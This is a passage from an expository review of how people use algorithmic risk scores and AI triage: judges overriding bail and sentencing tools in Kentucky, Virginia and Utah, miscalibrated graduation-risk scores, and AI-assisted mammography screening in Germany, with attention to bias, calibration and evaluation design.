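Kentucky judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The median judge overrode it about two thirds of the time, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 percentage points. Albright's estimates are larger partly because they count only release without money bail, and defendants given money bail could still pay to get out.

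The Intercept (2020) reports that judges were more likely to override a moderate label and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. A vague label leaves room for such differences, but an exact score might not remove them. In the Virginia courts where the tool had the most influence, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

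Some overrides reflect aims the score leaves out. Virginia's tool gave young offenders high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. This leniency would appear as error on an accuracy curve that counted only correct predictions of reoffending, so a designer would first have to agree with the court on what makes a good decision.

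Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that Virginia's tool reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use it less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

### Outcomes seen for only some decisions

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Suppose judges release 40 of 100 defendants with the same label, and 10 of the 40 offend. The judges were right about the other 30, and also about however many of the 60 detained defendants would have offended, so they were right in anywhere from 30 to 90 of the 100 cases. A designer can't narrow this range from court records alone, and so can't use them to plot an accuracy curve without further assumptions.

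McKay notes that judges also have a reason to be harsh, whichever display they see, because a mistaken release can become a scandal while a mistaken detention stays invisible.

Schools eventually learn whether every student graduates. But if a student with a red label gets help and graduates, the school may not be able to tell whether the prediction was wrong or the help worked.

Perdomo and colleagues could still check the scores against graduation rates, and found that the scores were too pessimistic. Roughly 80% of white students with a score of about 0.35 graduated on time, as did the same share of non-white students with a score of about 0.6. A counsellor who read the scores as probabilities of graduating on time would have been badly misled. Colours hide the misleading scores but don't correct the ranking, which put white students ahead of equally at-risk non-white students for help.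 Recalibrating the scores separately for each group would address both problems.

### Marks on mammograms

In German breast screening, two radiologists read every scan. The PRAIM study followed 12 screening sites as they introduced software that scores each scan between 0 and 1 but never shows the score. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed scans from 461,818 women, read by 119 radiologists.

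The software shows radiologists the "normal" tag in their list of cases before they open a scan. It shows the alert only if a radiologist has already judged a highly suspicious scan to be clear. The alert prompts the radiologist to reconsider and marks the suspicious area, so it gives more information than a bare probability could.

| Software's assessment | Share of scans in the AI group | Median reading time |
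|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59% | 16 seconds |
| Neither | 39% | 30 seconds |
| Suspicious enough for an alert | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a relative increase with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 31%. Radiologists using the software did not call back more women for further tests. The alert appeared for 2,233 women, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077, of whom 204 turned out to have cancer. They rejected it for the rest, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had a cancer that the radiologists missed.

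Radiologists may have read "normal" scans faster because the tag made them less careful, or because those scans were easier. A regression discontinuity at the cut-off for "normal" could help separate these explanations. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the scans tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, cancer detection would still have been 17% higher than without the software, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. This supports selective automation, but the calculation is hypothetical and was done after the fact.

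The study was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and some used it for scans tagged "normal" and switched to their usual program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to cases about equally likely to be read with or without the software. They found no sign of remaining bias, but weighting can't rule it out the way random assignment would.

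### A randomized trial of a whole tool

The closest thing to a direct test in the courts is a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of US jurisdictions use for bail decisions. The tool rates a defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which evaluates an earlier trial of the tool, explains that the formula reflects local resources and tolerance for misconduct. Two defendants with the same ratings can therefore get different recommendations in different places.

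*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges received the tool's assessment for a randomly chosen set of defendants. When the tool recommended release, judges set cash bail in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the assessment and about 72% if they had, going by the paper's counts. The recommendation had some influence, but judges still went against it most of the time. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that such tools have had at most modest effects on court decisions so far.

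The trial compared giving judges the whole package with giving them nothing, so it can't show whether they would have done better with exact probabilities. A court could test this by showing judges a calibrated probability for some defendants and a label for others, with the same recommendation in both groups. If one group had more releases and no more missed court dates or new arrests, its display would be better. This comparison wouldn't require guessing what detained defendants would have done if released.
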